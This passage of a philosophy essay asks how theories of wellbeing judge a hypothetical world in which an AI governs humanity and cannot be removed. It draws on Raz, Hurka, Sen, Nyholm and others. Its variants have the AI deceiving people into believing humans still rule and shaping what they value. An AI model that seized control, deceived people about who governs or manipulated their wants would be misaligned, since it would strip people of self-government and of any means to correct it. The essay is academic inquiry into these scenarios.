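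*Faring Well and Getting What You Want* (Heathwood 2014) gives a desire theorist's answer to objections of this kind. In its example, Charlie reads in a philosophy journal that freedom is good for people whether or not they want it, so he moves to a state with higher speed limits. He never wants to drive faster, and the new freedom brings him nothing else he wants, so he concludes that he is no better off. Heathwood agrees, and thinks the same would be true of any supposed good in which a person had no interest at all. Peter Railton, whom Heathwood quotes elsewhere, calls the idea that people's own good might fail to engage them "intolerably alienated".

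He also separates welfare from morality. He accepts that the murderer Ted Bundy was well off until the police caught him, but still condemns what Bundy did. A desire theorist can similarly say that slavery wrongs even a person who doesn't mind it, and that an AI ruling without consent wrongs Ana's husband without making his life worse. The slave owners' defence would then fail even if their claim about happiness were true. The owners were also poor witnesses, since they profited from slavery and the people they described could not safely contradict them.

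This reply deals with the charge that the theory excuses slavery, but Charlie's case is too minor to show that a person can lose all political power without harm. He gains a freedom that hardly anyone would miss, and he keeps all the important ones. It is much harder to believe that a man who is indifferent to his own enslavement has lost nothing, partly because slavery may have made him indifferent. Desire theorists have to accept that he has lost nothing or explain why his indifference doesn't count.

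They can add that few people are like the husband. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed an experiment to separate the value people place on making a decision from the benefits of making it. A large majority of their subjects valued the right to decide for its own sake. But Ana still decides how to spend her own days, and wanting that is different from wanting humanity to govern itself. The finding is better evidence that most people would be worse off if the AI took over their daily choices as well.

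## Objective lists: which goods survive

Ana's husband has never cared who governs, so desire theorists hold that he lost nothing when the AI took over. An objective-list theorist can hold that having a say in public affairs is good for people whether or not they want it, and that he has therefore lost as much as Ana.

Which goods survive depends on what belongs on the list, and philosophers have proposed very different lists. William Frankena's, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, is one of the longest. It runs from life and consciousness to good reputation, and it includes power, freedom and adventure. By that standard, everyone in Ana's town is missing something. The three lists below are shorter, and none includes power.

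### Three lists

In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), the legal philosopher John Finnis lists seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. Practical reasonableness roughly means using one's own intelligence to decide how to act and what sort of person to be. *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights* (Tollefsen, 2020) explains that Finnis later redescribed play as "excellence-in-performance, for its own sake", which people can find in work as well as in games.

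James Griffin's list in *Well-Being* (1986), as Skelton (2011) reports it in *Griffin, James Patrick*, consists of accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment, deep personal relations and "the components of human existence", by which Griffin meant autonomy, liberty and the basic capabilities people need in order to act. Griffin did not then consider himself an objective-list theorist. He thought these things were good for people because people would want them if they properly appreciated them. But he also thought that anyone who sees no value in accomplishment has failed to understand it, so in practice his verdicts are close to an objective-list theorist's. In *'Wellbeing', 'welfare', 'utility' and 'quality of life'*, Griffin (1998) writes of a "list-account" and says that only the items on the list enhance life.

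Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue.

| Good | Finnis | Griffin | Fletcher | In Ana's world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life and health | Life | Basic capabilities | – | Stays |
| Pleasure | – | Enjoyment | Pleasure, happiness | Stays |
| Beauty | Aesthetic experience | – | – | Stays |
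| Religion | Religion | – | – | Stays |
| Play | Play | – | – | Stays |
| Running one's own life | Practical reasonableness | Autonomy, liberty | – | Stays |
| Friendship | Sociability | Deep personal relations | Friendship | Shrinks a little |
| Virtue | – | – | Virtue | Shrinks a little |
| Knowledge | Knowledge | Understanding | – | Discovery shrinks, learning may grow |
| Achievement | – | Accomplishment | Achievement | Shrinks |
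| Self-respect | – | – | Self-respect | Uncertain |
| A share in running society | – | Perhaps part of autonomy or liberty | – | Goes |

The only thing Ana loses completely is a share in running society, which none of the three philosophers lists by name. She has less scope for virtue because she has fewer occasions for courage or for helping the poor, though she has as many as ever for patience and honesty. Self-respect is harder to judge. She might find it humiliating to live under a ruler nobody can remove, or she might accept it as a fact of life and not feel humiliated.

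The lists differ most over autonomy. Griffin includes it, as do Hooker in *The Elements of Well-Being* and Rice (2013) in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*. Finnis lists practical reasonableness, which is close to it. Fletcher leaves out autonomy, along with freedom, love and the appreciation of beauty, but only because he had no space to test them. On his list as it stands, the end of human control can harm Ana only by damaging another good on the list, such as her self-respect.

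Finnis's good of play survives better than one might expect. Tollefsen distinguishes work from play by saying that work meets a need. A doctor succeeds by restoring someone's health, whereas a chess player succeeds by the standards of chess. Doctors can also enjoy practising medicine well for its own sake, so the same activity can be both work and play. In Ana's world the AI meets every need better than people do, so a surgeon who insisted on operating would be giving her patient worse treatment for the sake of her own performance. Ana's choir and sailing are unaffected. NLNRAC's *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory*, which describes the later work of Finnis and his colleagues, lists "skilled work and play" as a single good. Ana seems to keep the play but lose much of the skilled work.

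### Knowledge nobody can check

Suppose the AI tells Ana what dark matter is made of. She could not have found this out herself, and no physicist can check the answer.

Most people learned almost everything they know about the inside of the sun from someone else, and they can't check it any more than Ana can check the AI's answer. If the AI has always been right before, she has a good reason to believe it. But she may have no grasp of why the answer is true, and several of these philosophers think that matters. Griffin lists understanding, which an answer without an explanation doesn't supply. Hooker follows the Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka in holding that broad, explanatory knowledge, such as the basic truths of physics, is worth more than narrow, shallow knowledge, such as the batting averages of a team's middling players in one month decades ago.

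On this view, the value of what Ana learns depends on how well the AI can teach. If she can follow its explanation step by step, she will understand dark matter better than any physicist alive today, and her life will contain more of this good than it would in a world run by people. But some explanations may be too complicated for any human to follow. Ana would then have a true sentence that she couldn't connect to anything else she knows, which seems worth little more to her than a batting average.

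Today, someone who takes a physicist's word for something is usually relying, in the end, on a person who understands it, but in Ana's world they may be relying on the AI instead. This is also a loss, and a serious one for people who would have made discoveries and perhaps for humanity, but it hardly affects Ana because she was never going to be a physicist.

Fletcher suggests that knowledge doesn't need its own place on the list. He argues that when knowledge seems good for someone, the real good is reaching an intellectual goal or exercising an intellectual virtue. If he is right, being told the answer isn't good for Ana in itself, though spending a year working through the explanation might be. Hooker points out that people sometimes gain important knowledge without looking for it, so it isn't an achievement, and he thinks their lives are still better for it. For example, if the AI mentioned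 in passing that Ana had a half-brother, she would learn something important without achieving anything.

Hooker adds that important facts about oneself matter more than general truths about physics. This counts against the deceived variant, in which Ana may know all about dark matter but is wrong about who governs her and whether anyone reads her book. Hooker describes an amateur sleuth who spends her last five years investigating a child's disappearance and dies wrongly believing she has solved it. Like the sleuth, the deceived Ana has all the pleasure of success without having succeeded, so she is worse off even if the list includes achievement but not knowledge.

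### Friends who do not need help

Aristotle distinguished friendships based on usefulness, pleasure and virtue. In a friendship of virtue, each person seeks what is truly good for the other. Tollefsen reports that Finnis renames friendships of pleasure "relationships of play", because the friends value doing something together for its own sake, even if they are only swapping jokes.

Under the AI, friendships based only on usefulness have no purpose, because nobody needs a neighbour to mind the children or lend a ladder. Aristotle thought these the lowest kind of friendship, but they often turn into something better. People who meet because one of them needs a lift to work can end up at each other's weddings. Ana already has her friends from school, but her grandchildren would have to make friends without ever needing anyone. It is hard to predict how well they would do. Rich and retired people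 have friends, but most of them first spent years depending on other people.

The friendships that Aristotle ranked highest raise a harder problem, because in them Ana wants what is good for her friend, and the AI can provide much of that without her. If he falls ill, the AI will cure him, and her help with the treatment would only get in the way. But people who are ill usually want company too, and they want it from particular people. A better friend couldn't replace Ana the way a better nurse could replace a nurse, because what she offers includes the thirty years they have known each other.

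Hooker's example of a good friendship involves very little practical help. Frieda has seen the good in Markus, forgiven him and stayed interested in him for decades, although he is moody, conflicted and sometimes self-destructive. An AI could give Markus better advice than Frieda does, but it couldn't forgive him for what he did to her. Hooker uses the case to argue that friendship isn't only a kind of achievement, because a person with many achievements and no friends would gain far more from a first friend than from one more achievement. This is reassuring for Ana, since friendship could then keep its value even if achievement lost most of its own.

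Ana does lose something, though, because friends show their loyalty partly by doing difficult things for each other, and she has few opportunities to do so. She may feel this most with her daughters. If they take every hard question to the AI, they will still love her but will rarely ask for her advice. Most parents would regard that as a loss, even if the AI's advice was better.

### The pit and the island

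Autonomy can mean several things. Hooker proposes that a person's life contains autonomy to the extent that she has a variety of important options, her choices reflect her own judgements about what is valuable, and she has thought about those judgements at least once. Ana seems to do well on all three. In the shaped-wants variant she does badly, because the AI controls her choices by controlling what she values.

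The idea that autonomy requires good options owes much to the philosopher Joseph Raz, who illustrated it with two characters in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). The Man in the Pit has fallen into a hole and will spend the rest of his life there. He has enough food and isn't in pain, but he can hardly move, and he can decide only when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. The Hounded Woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her. She needs all her strength and intelligence to stay alive and can never think about anything else.

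Raz says that neither of them is autonomous, although both make choices all day. The man has only trivial options, and the woman can't choose what kind of life to lead because a wrong choice may kill her. An adequate range of options must include long-term ones that shape a life as well as small everyday ones, and the options must differ from one another. Raz remarks that hundreds of identical houses in identical places offer no real choice, unlike a town flat and a suburban house.

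An AI that removes hunger and danger takes people off the island, but its critics fear that it then puts them in the pit. Ana's options are clearly better than those of the man in the pit. She chose to marry and have children, and she could leave her husband, join a religious order or spend ten years learning to build boats. These decisions would shape the rest of her life.

Raz's point about the houses gives the critics a better argument. If boatbuilding, medicine and local history have all become pastimes, Ana's hundreds of options may really be one option, which is to choose a hobby. This seems exaggerated, because bringing up a child is very different from joining a monastery, even if the AI could run the nursery and the monastery perfectly well. Ana can no longer live a life in which strangers depend on what she does, but she still passes Raz's test, because it concerns the range of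 options as a whole and doesn't require any particular one.

Raz also requires independence, meaning that others don't coerce or manipulate the person. The AI makes laws and presumably enforces them, as governments do now, and Ana can't vote it out. But it doesn't direct her life. Beate Rössler's *Autonomy* describes a common belief that people can't live well if others force them to do "existentially significant things" against their will. Nobody forces Ana to do such things. In the chosen variant, she has made one very large autonomous decision in the past, but her present options are the same.

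Griffin allowed that autonomy might be too much for some people. In a passage from *Well-Being* that appears in the blog post *Griffin* (2006), he imagines a woman called Jessica, for whom "autonomy might not be the thing" to pursue. Skelton quotes his explanation that autonomy might make a person so anxious that he would be better off without it. Jessica's anxiety probably comes from choices about her own life, and she would still have to make those under AI rule in Ana's town. She could ask the AI to make them for her, but it wouldn't need to govern everyone else to do that.

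### Is control good in itself?

Raz's test is about having options, which is different from having control over what rules one's society. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, argues that people have more control over a thing when it acts in line with their values or instructions, when they understand and can monitor it, and when they can intervene in what it does or stop it. The AI mostly acts in line with Ana's values, and she can see the results, but she barely understands how it decides and can't steer or stop it.

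Nyholm suggests that AI systems that share human values are to some extent under human control. This seems too generous in Ana's case. A kind father may do much of what his small child would like, but the child doesn't control him. Nyholm's own example of indirect control is a passenger whose driver turns when asked, whereas Ana's AI can refuse her requests.

Nyholm argues that the value of control depends on who is controlling what. Self-control may be good in itself. The Stoics considered it part of virtue, and Kant treated it as part of a person's inner worth, though good only when combined with a good will. Controlling another person is usually bad in itself. He also mentions Martha Nussbaum, who thinks that a good and dignified life includes a right to take part in politics.

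Ana still has control over herself. To show that she has lost something good in itself, a follower of Nyholm could argue that controlling an AI is sometimes a form of self-control. Nyholm thinks this is possible when people or organisations use an AI to pursue their own goals, so that it becomes an extension of their agency. Losing control of the AI would then be a loss of self-control, like losing control of one's car after drinking too much. But Ana never controlled the AI, so if anyone lost self-control in this way, it was humanity as a group or the company that built the AI. In the chosen variant, people handed over control with clear judgement, so even they did not lose self-control.

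A simpler argument is that being under someone else's control is bad in itself, which Nyholm says people generally believe. His examples, slavery and bosses with too much power over their staff, both involve one person controlling another, and he doubts that an AI could be a person. If subjection is bad because someone who should be your equal treats you as an inferior, an AI that isn't a person may not harm Ana in that way. But if it is bad to live at the mercy of any will other than your own, her position is as bad as that of an absolute monarch's subject. Many people will find this second explanation convincing, but they need an argument for it, because the familiar cases of subjection all involve people.

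### Why these goods, and how much of each?

Critics complain that objective-list theory doesn't specify how much each good matters. Fletcher openly leaves this question for later work. He points out that two people could accept his list but disagree about whether some amount of any one good is enough for a good life, or whether certain goods are necessary however much a person has of the others. Ana's life is good if friendship and pleasure are enough, but not if a good life requires serious achievement, since friendships can't make up for her lack of it.

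Griffin thought the right balance differs from person to person. Nicholas, another of his characters, is so absorbed in his work that enjoyment counts for little in his life and accomplishment for a lot. Skelton finds this arbitrary. If individual differences can determine how much accomplishment matters to someone, he asks, why can't they make it not matter at all?

Griffin has an answer in *Contra el modelo del gusto*, the Spanish version of an essay against treating values as tastes. Someone who prefers pears to apples gets more from a pear because he likes pears more, and nobody can say he is mistaken. But wanting something isn't always enough to make it valuable. Griffin might want to walk home without stepping on a line in the pavement. That would be good for him only if it was fun or relieved his boredom, and anyone can see the value of those things. On this view, the items on the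 list have to make sense as goods for any human being, while their weights depend on what a particular person can get out of them, so differences between people affect the weights and not the items. The view doesn't include a way to work out the weights, which is the difficult part for Ana's husband.

Critics also complain that the list looks arbitrary. Fletcher replies that every explanation stops somewhere. Hedonists can't say much about why pleasure is good for people, and desire theorists can't say much about why getting what one wants is good. Rice defends a list of several goods that share no underlying feature. Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014) accepts that a theory is more appealing if it can unify its values, but finds no persuasive reason to prefer theories with only a few goods. These are fair replies to anyone who objects to having a list at all, but they help less in choosing between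 lists. Whether Ana has lost anything by losing self-government may depend on that choice.

To decide what belongs on the list, Fletcher and Hooker compare two lives that are the same except that one contains more of the supposed good. If that life seems better, the good may belong on the list, unless something else explains the difference. Hooker thinks a more autonomous life is better than a less autonomous one with just as much pleasure, friendship, achievement and knowledge. But he defines autonomy as having important options and choosing among them by one's own judgment. Ana can do most of this, so a share in government has to be tested separately.

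Swiss women gained the vote in national elections in 1971. Suppose one woman died just before this and another, whose life was otherwise the same, lived long enough to vote once. It isn't obvious that the second woman's life went better for her. Those who think it did may be responding to the insult of being denied something that men had, which Ana doesn't face because nobody in her world has a vote. The example suggests that the intuition that self-government is good for individuals is weaker than the same intuition about friendship, and that some of its strength comes from ideas about equality. It doesn't prove that self-government is worthless to individuals, since a single vote is a very small share of it.

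Hooker also tests a good by asking whether people feel sorry for someone who lacks it. They pity the friendless, but they don't usually pity people for failing to live morally, so he tentatively concludes that living morally isn't a separate part of wellbeing. The payroll clerk might not pity Ana, but envy of her free time could be blocking his sympathy, as anger at a criminal can. Hooker also notes that people may feel no sympathy for someone who has more of the other goods to compensate, and Ana has plenty of those.

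### Goods that have to be wanted

Many people dislike the idea that something could be good for Ana's husband when he neither wants nor enjoys it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that this is elitist, and answers that a theory could be elitist and true, and that even if something is good for a person, that doesn't entitle anyone to force it on him. A list theorist who thinks politics would be good for the husband can still leave him alone.

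Fletcher answers that everything on his list already involves a positive attitude. Nobody can be a friend without caring about someone, or achieve something without aiming at it. This works for his six goods, but it would be harder to apply to a share in government, which many voters now have without caring about it.

Other philosophers accept hybrid theories, such as the mixed view that Bramble attacked, on which certain goods count only if the person also enjoys or wants them. If self-government is one of these goods, Ana has lost something because she cares about it, while her husband has lost nothing. A desire theorist would agree about both of them, but the two theories disagree about worthless desires. John Rawls imagined a person whose main aim in life is to count blades of grass. A simple desire theorist has to say that each successful count is good for him, but a hybrid theorist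 can deny it.

In Raz's version, wellbeing consists in the wholehearted and successful pursuit of worthwhile goals. He accepts the surprising consequence that lying on a beach and enjoying the sun makes his life no better unless sunbathing fits in with how he lives, as it would for a beach bum. Hooker objects that if Ajay is given a delicious drink every night before bed, or particularly pleasant dreams, he is surely a little better off. Hooker also thinks Raz is wrong to require a positive attitude to every good. A woman might resent a relationship for years before realising that it was one of the best things in her life, and it would have been good for her even if she had never realised this.

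If Hooker is right, Ana's grandchildren could be missing something valuable by not governing themselves, even if they never wanted to, whereas Raz's theory implies that they lose little as long as they have other worthwhile goals. But his theory could be less favorable to Ana herself. He says that wholehearted pursuit leaves no room for resentment or pathological self-doubt, and that people must believe their goals are worthwhile. Ana enjoys writing her history and, on most mornings, thinks it worth doing. If seeing the AI do it better without effort convinced her that it was pointless, Raz would have to say that the work was no longer good for her, however well the book turned out.

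## Perfectionism: practical reason without real stakes

A perfectionist can disagree with Raz about Ana's book. Even if she thought it pointless, writing it would use her judgement, memory and patience, and perfectionists think that using such human capacities is what makes a life go well. But most of them especially value practical reason, the capacity to set aims and pursue them, and Ana may not be able to use it fully when nothing very important depends on her decisions.

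### From Aristotle to Bradford

Aristotle thought that living by reason is the characteristic activity of human beings, as playing the flute is for flute players, and that people live well when they do it well. He took reason to include deliberating about what to do as well as understanding the world. Citizens used it in public by taking turns at ruling and being ruled, but Ana is ruled without ever getting a turn to rule.

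Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) gave the idea its most detailed modern form. As von Kriegstein explains in *Perfection and Success*, Hurka begins with the properties people must have to be human. These include theoretical rationality, which people use to form beliefs, and practical rationality, which they use to pursue goals. Much like G. E. Moore, Hurka rejects the notion of "good for", so he would say that Ana's life contains less good, not that it is worse for her. Von Kriegstein still treats the view as a theory of wellbeing because it answers the same questions.

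Richard Kraut's *What Is Good and Why* (2007) supports a more favorable view of Ana's life. Kraut holds that people flourish by developing and enjoying their natural powers, which include sensing, feeling and getting on with others as well as thinking. Singing and sailing with old friends use nearly all of these powers. Gwen Bradford, in *Problems for Perfectionism* (2017), focuses on characteristically human capacities. She counts the will as one of them and thinks people exercise it through intense effort, an idea that also underlies her theory of achievement. Ana can still make that kind of effort, since sailing through a gale is as hard when an AI governs as when a parliament does.

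### Two Tuesdays

In a lecture updating his book, Hurka (2024) says two things make a goal worth more to the person who achieves it. One is how far the goal extends across time, places and people, so planning next summer's festival counts for more than planning tonight's supper. Other animals can deliberately affect only what is around them now, and Hurka thinks people who pursue distant goals use rational powers that animals lack. Each increase in extent presumably adds less value than the last, as he says it does for knowledge. Otherwise a goal that affected a million people would be worth a million times as much as one that affected a single person.

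The other factor, which Hurka thinks may matter more, is how many lesser goals a goal organises. Each goal a person achieves gets one unit of value, plus one for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. If Ana achieves seven unrelated goals, she gets 7 units. If six of them are means to the seventh, the seventh is worth 7 and the total is 13. If four small goals serve two larger ones, which in turn serve one ultimate goal, the total is 17. Hurka attaches no importance to the exact figures. He also gives more credit for varied means than for repetitive ones, so an assembly-line worker's thousands of identical movements add little value.

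Suppose Ana spends one Tuesday working on a choir festival that will take place next June, and another campaigning to let humans overrule the AI.

| Goals | Festival | Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Four small ones | Music, soloists, hall, seats: 4 × 1 = 4 | Leaflets, speakers, hall, helpers: 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Two larger ones | A programme and a place to sing: 2 × 3 = 6 | A petition and a public meeting: 2 × 3 = 6 |
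| The ultimate one | The festival takes place: 7 | Humans can overrule the AI: 0 or 3.5 |
| Total | 17 | 10 or 13.5 |

A single Tuesday can get 17 units because Hurka counts everything that serves a goal, whenever the person does it. If he counted only what Ana was doing that day, she would get 6 units, or 24 over four days instead of 68. Hurka's method also makes Tuesday's value depend on later events. If the festival never takes place, the afternoon she spent looking for soloists was worth less than it seemed.

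The campaign gets at least 10 units because lower goals keep their value when the goal above them fails. Ana did fill the hall and collect the signatures. A competent attempt at the ultimate goal might get half the usual credit, which gives the 3.5. But according to Joseph Moore (2024), in *Event Summary*, Hurka thinks competence is knowing and using the means that make success most likely. Since nothing Ana does can make success any likelier, it is doubtful that she can pursue this goal competently.

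The campaign extends much further than the festival because it concerns everyone alive now or in the future. If a competent failure also gets half credit for extent, this reach would have to be worth more than 7 extra units for the campaign to overtake the festival. If the attempt isn't competent, its reach adds nothing. Ana would do better to aim lower, for example by trying to keep the idea of self-government alive among the town's teenagers. If she succeeded, her day would be worth 17 units again, plus something for extent.

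Hurka's measure lets us describe fairly precisely what people lose when an AI governs. Aristotle's main example of a practical life was a political one, which makes sense to Hurka because political leaders achieve goals that include so many people. Nobody in Ana's world can do that. Most people never could, but Hurka also gives credit to those who see their small part as a contribution to a large group's goal. The payroll clerk gets a little of this credit when he votes. Ana can get it from the choir but not from politics.

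### Wishing and choosing

Aristotle would question whether Ana can choose the campaign's ultimate goal. He held that people can wish for impossible things, such as never dying, but can choose only what they think is in their power. His word for choice, *proairesis*, means settling on an action after deliberating about it.

Scaltsas (2023) argues in *Reconceiving ‘Wellbeing’ in AI Governance* that wellbeing as Aristotle understood it requires this kind of choice. A well-designed AI could give everyone access to health services, education, work and housing, but it would decide what was good for each person and leave people to carry out its decisions. Scaltsas calls this "social prosperity" and denies that it is wellbeing. He asks whether prosperity could justify sacrificing wellbeing, and whether people will be able to decide this democratically.

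Ana has more choice than the people Scaltsas describes. The AI allocates her town's land and energy, but she chose her husband, her work and her friends. A perfectionist who agrees with Scaltsas has to add that practical reason needs public decisions as well as private ones. Perfectionists differ over this. In an encyclopedia entry also called *Perfectionism*, Hurka (2021) notes that some versions have been hostile to liberty, but a version that counts autonomy or self-direction as a good favours it.

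His question about democracy fits the chosen variant, in which people knowingly hand over control. On Hurka's measure, taking part in that decision, the last of its kind, would be one of the most valuable uses of practical reason in history, because the decision affects everyone permanently.

### Does the choice have to matter?

Hurka considers a goal's extent and structure but not whether the goal is worth reaching. He says running a soft-drink company well is an achievement because it takes intricate decisions about production, marketing and distribution, even though the world is arguably no better if people drink Coke instead of Pepsi. He thinks the same of success in games, following the philosopher Bernard Suits. On this view, Ana uses practical reason as fully in her festival as a minister does in a housing plan with the same structure, except that the housing plan affects more people.

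This is plausible given what organising a festival involves. Ana has to decide what sort of festival she wants, persuade people to help, keep track of dozens of tasks and rehearse on evenings when she would rather go sailing. Von Kriegstein points out that using a capacity fully doesn't even require success. Someone who makes an excellent plan, carries it out with great effort and fails through bad luck has used her practical reason as much as if she had succeeded. If success doesn't affect how fully she used it, it is hard to see why the importance of succeeding would.

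Some major choices also have no right answer that the AI could give. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall assumes that certain good options are on a par, or that nothing determines which is better, and argues that people can realise autonomy by choosing among them. Suppose Ana's elder daughter can't decide whether to build boats or become a nun. The AI could describe both lives to her in perfect detail, but if neither is better, she still has to choose. Her decision will greatly affect her life, even if nobody else's safety depends on it.

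The opposing case depends on what the AI does when people make mistakes. Suppose it allows small ones but prevents serious ones. If Ana forgets to check the stage, the AI will have it repaired before anyone falls through. She is then rather like a learner driver whose instructor has a second brake pedal. The learner really does steer and watch the mirrors, but she is practising to drive alone, whereas Ana will always have the AI as a backup.

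Hurka's account of why complex plans are difficult gives this comparison some support. Such plans contain many points at which one failure can ruin everything, and they demand constant self-monitoring and a variety of skills. Ana still needs the skills, but the AI has removed the points at which a failure could be disastrous. But the AI won't stop her choosing dull music or quarrelling with the soloists, and if she cares about the festival, these failures will matter to her a great deal.

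Hurka also requires that a person succeed because of her own competence. A tightrope walker who crosses above a net still crosses by her own skill, and Ana's successes are likewise her own as long as the AI doesn't step in. If it quietly corrects her mistakes, she has less to be proud of than she thinks, and she can't find out how much less.

The guardian does more damage to capacities for handling danger. It is hard to learn to make life-or-death decisions calmly if lives are never at stake. Pilots learn much of this in simulators, so practice can both develop a skill and use it. But they know they will one day carry passengers, and they might take the simulator less seriously if nobody ever flew.

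Anyone who thinks real consequences matter must explain why, and the value of using one's capacities doesn't explain it. Von Kriegstein raises a similar problem about success. If only developing and exercising capacities is good for people, a competent failure is as good for them as an achievement, and a justified false belief is as good as knowledge. He finds this hard to accept. When the Wright brothers learned to keep their aircraft in the air, their local newspaper praised their persistence but admired their success above all.

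In the deceived variant, the AI has given Ana excellent evidence that humans still govern. She reasons well in believing it, so a strict perfectionist has to say that the mistake does not reduce her wellbeing. Hurka can say that it does, because he values a justified false belief less than knowledge. A perfectionist could also give extra value to decisions with real consequences, but this would add a second good to the exercise of capacities, and that good would need its own defence.

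### Angela's retirement

In *Well-Being and Virtue*, Haybron (2007) denies that people are better off whenever they use their capacities more fully. His example is Angela, a distinguished British diplomat of sixty-two who plans to retire early to a villa in Tuscany. She has friends nearby and grandchildren in Milan, and looks forward to good food, country walks and catching up on her reading. A crisis breaks out abroad, and the government asks her to help prevent a war. She accepts, works well for six years, and has five pleasant years of retirement before a stroke kills her. If she had refused, she would have had eleven years of retirement.

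Haybron thinks Angela would clearly have been better off retiring early, although the post makes more use of her abilities and is more admirable. Some Aristotelians reply that a truly virtuous person doesn't regard acting well as a sacrifice. Haybron answers that Angela would be right to feel insulted if her superiors behaved as though she had given up nothing.

Ana already has something like the life that Angela gave up. If life in Tuscany would have been better for Angela, a world where no one ever needs to prevent a war might be better for people too, even though they would use less of their abilities.

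In *Working Hard and Kicking Back*, Kauppinen (2009) replies that perfectionists should look at the balance of a whole life. Angela's career has already made full use of her practical intelligence and left little time for friends and family, so in retirement she would develop the capacities she has neglected. To show how this could work, Kauppinen scores three capacities from 0 to 100, weights them by importance and subtracts each one's distance from their average.

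| Capacity | Takes the post | Retires early |
|---|---|---|
| Most important (× 1.5) | 80 | 60 |
| Next (× 1) | 50 | 50 |
| Least important (× 0.8) | 20 | 37 |
| Weighted total | 186 | 169.6 |
| Deduction for imbalance | 60 | 24 |
| Result | 126 | 145.6 |

Kauppinen makes the last deduction 25 instead of 24, which doesn't affect the result. Retirement wins because it gives Angela a more balanced life.

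This defends perfectionism against Haybron's example but makes its judgment of Ana's world harsher. Kauppinen also imagines a second diplomat who never had a chance to show what she could do and has taken life easy instead. When she is finally offered an important post, he thinks it would be best for her to accept. Ana's daughters have always taken life easy in this sense, but they will never get such an offer.

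How much they lose depends on whether practical reason needs real stakes. Suppose one daughter would score 60 for practical reason, 50 for learning and 60 for friendship if organising festivals counted in full. With Kauppinen's weights, her total is about 175. If planning under a guardian counts for only half, her practical reason score falls to 30 and her total to about 110. Of the 65 points she loses, 45 come directly from the lower practical reason score and 20 from the imbalance it creates.

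Another of Haybron's cases is more favourable to the AI. Frank, a successful artist, takes in Dennis, a severely disabled boy whose parents have died. Caring for him leaves Frank little time for serious painting, friends, sailing, chess or his jazz group. Haybron uses the case to separate two meanings of perfection, since Frank becomes more admirable but makes less use of his capacities as a whole. Ana's world offers fewer chances for perfection in the first sense but more in the second, because an AI that gave Dennis excellent care would let Frank go on painting and playing the bass. Frank might still adopt Dennis to give him a home, but he would no longer have to give up nearly everything else.

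### Why human nature?

All these verdicts assume that certain capacities are good to use because they are central to human nature. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Dale Dorsey object that human nature also includes properties that seem to do nobody any good. If the central properties are those every human must have, they include taking up space, though taking up more space doesn't make anyone's life better, and if they are those only humans have, they probably include the ability to forge a signature.

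Perfectionists can't simply leave out the worthless properties. George Sher, a perfectionist, concedes that his argument would be circular if he said both that activities are valuable because they use fundamental capacities and that capacities are fundamental because using them is valuable.

Von Kriegstein also reports Dorsey's argument that people would never revise their views about wellbeing to fit a theory of human nature, however convincing. Suppose biologists proved that humans are natural followers, who evolved to obey a strong leader and feel most at ease when they do. People who think Ana has lost something by not governing herself would hardly conclude that the AI was helping her fulfil her nature. They would be more likely to say that people should sometimes rise above their nature, which suggests that their view was never really based on human nature.

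Kraut's method avoids some of this difficulty. As Kauppinen describes it, Kraut defends perfectionism as the theory that best unifies people's considered judgements about particular lives, rather than inferring what is good from biological facts. But von Kriegstein points out that if perfectionists adjust their account of human nature until it matches those judgements, the match is no evidence for the theory. The theory would then not help decide whether Ana needs a share in government, because people's judgements about that conflict.

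In *On Normative Ethics* (2014), Hurka writes that he too has become more sceptical about basing the good on human nature, though he stands by his account of knowledge and achievement. His measure can therefore be used in an objective-list theory to help judge how much each achievement is worth. But practical reason would then be one good among several, and others could outweigh it. Hurka accepts that even a life with no overall plan can be best for someone if planning would deprive her of too much pleasure or knowledge. Ana has plenty of pleasure and more access to knowledge than anyone before her, so on this view she could lose much of the value of practical reason and still have a very good life.

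## The capability approach: provision without freedom

Perfectionists judge Ana by what she does with her capacities. Capability theorists also look at what she could have done instead, so they can say she has lost something even on a day when she does exactly what she would have done in a world run by people.

Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, proposed the approach in a 1979 lecture called "Equality of What?" He thought possessions and happiness were both poor measures of how people are doing. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, describes two people with identical bicycles, one of whom is disabled and can't use his to get around. Counting their possessions would miss this difference, and so would asking how they feel, if the disabled owner has come to terms with staying at home.

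### Fasting and starving

A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being well nourished, and a capability is the real freedom to achieve it. Sen illustrates the difference with two people who eat equally little, one fasting and the other starving. They might be equally undernourished, but only the one who is fasting could choose to eat more.

Standard consumer theory doesn't account for this difference. It implies that a shopper who would have bought apples anyway loses nothing when every other fruit disappears from the shop. Sen thinks she does lose something, because choosing may be valuable in itself. He writes x/S for choosing x from the set of options S. If the options shrink to a set T that still includes x, she can still choose x, but she now gets x/T instead of x/S.

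Suppose Ana's husband never bothered to vote when he still could. He was like the person who is fasting, because he stayed out of politics by choice, but now he couldn't take part even if he wanted to. His days are the same but he has fewer options, so a capability theorist can count a loss where a desire theorist finds none. The loss may be small, because his abstention never meant anything to him, whereas people who fast usually do it out of devotion or in protest, and going without food means something to them because they could eat.

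Sen also valued political freedom for its effects. Between 1958 and 1961, a famine in China killed somewhere between 16 and 30 million people, and the controlled press did not report it. India had had no famine since independence, and Sen gave newspapers and opposition parties much of the credit, because they made it dangerous for a government to let people starve. But China's public provision of food and health care kept its death rates outside famines much lower than India's. By his calculation, India had 3.3 million more deaths in 1981 than it would have had at Chinese rates, and nine years of such excess deaths would exceed the toll of the Chinese famine. An AI that always feeds and treats everyone would combine China's health care with India's safety from famine.

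Sen thought political freedom also mattered in itself. As evidence that even the poorest people care about it, he cited the election in which Indians voted out Indira Gandhi's government after emergency rule. But emergency rule had brought mass arrests and forced sterilisations, and voters may have been rejecting those. The result doesn't show how they would have voted on a ruler who committed no such abuses.

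### Wellbeing and agency

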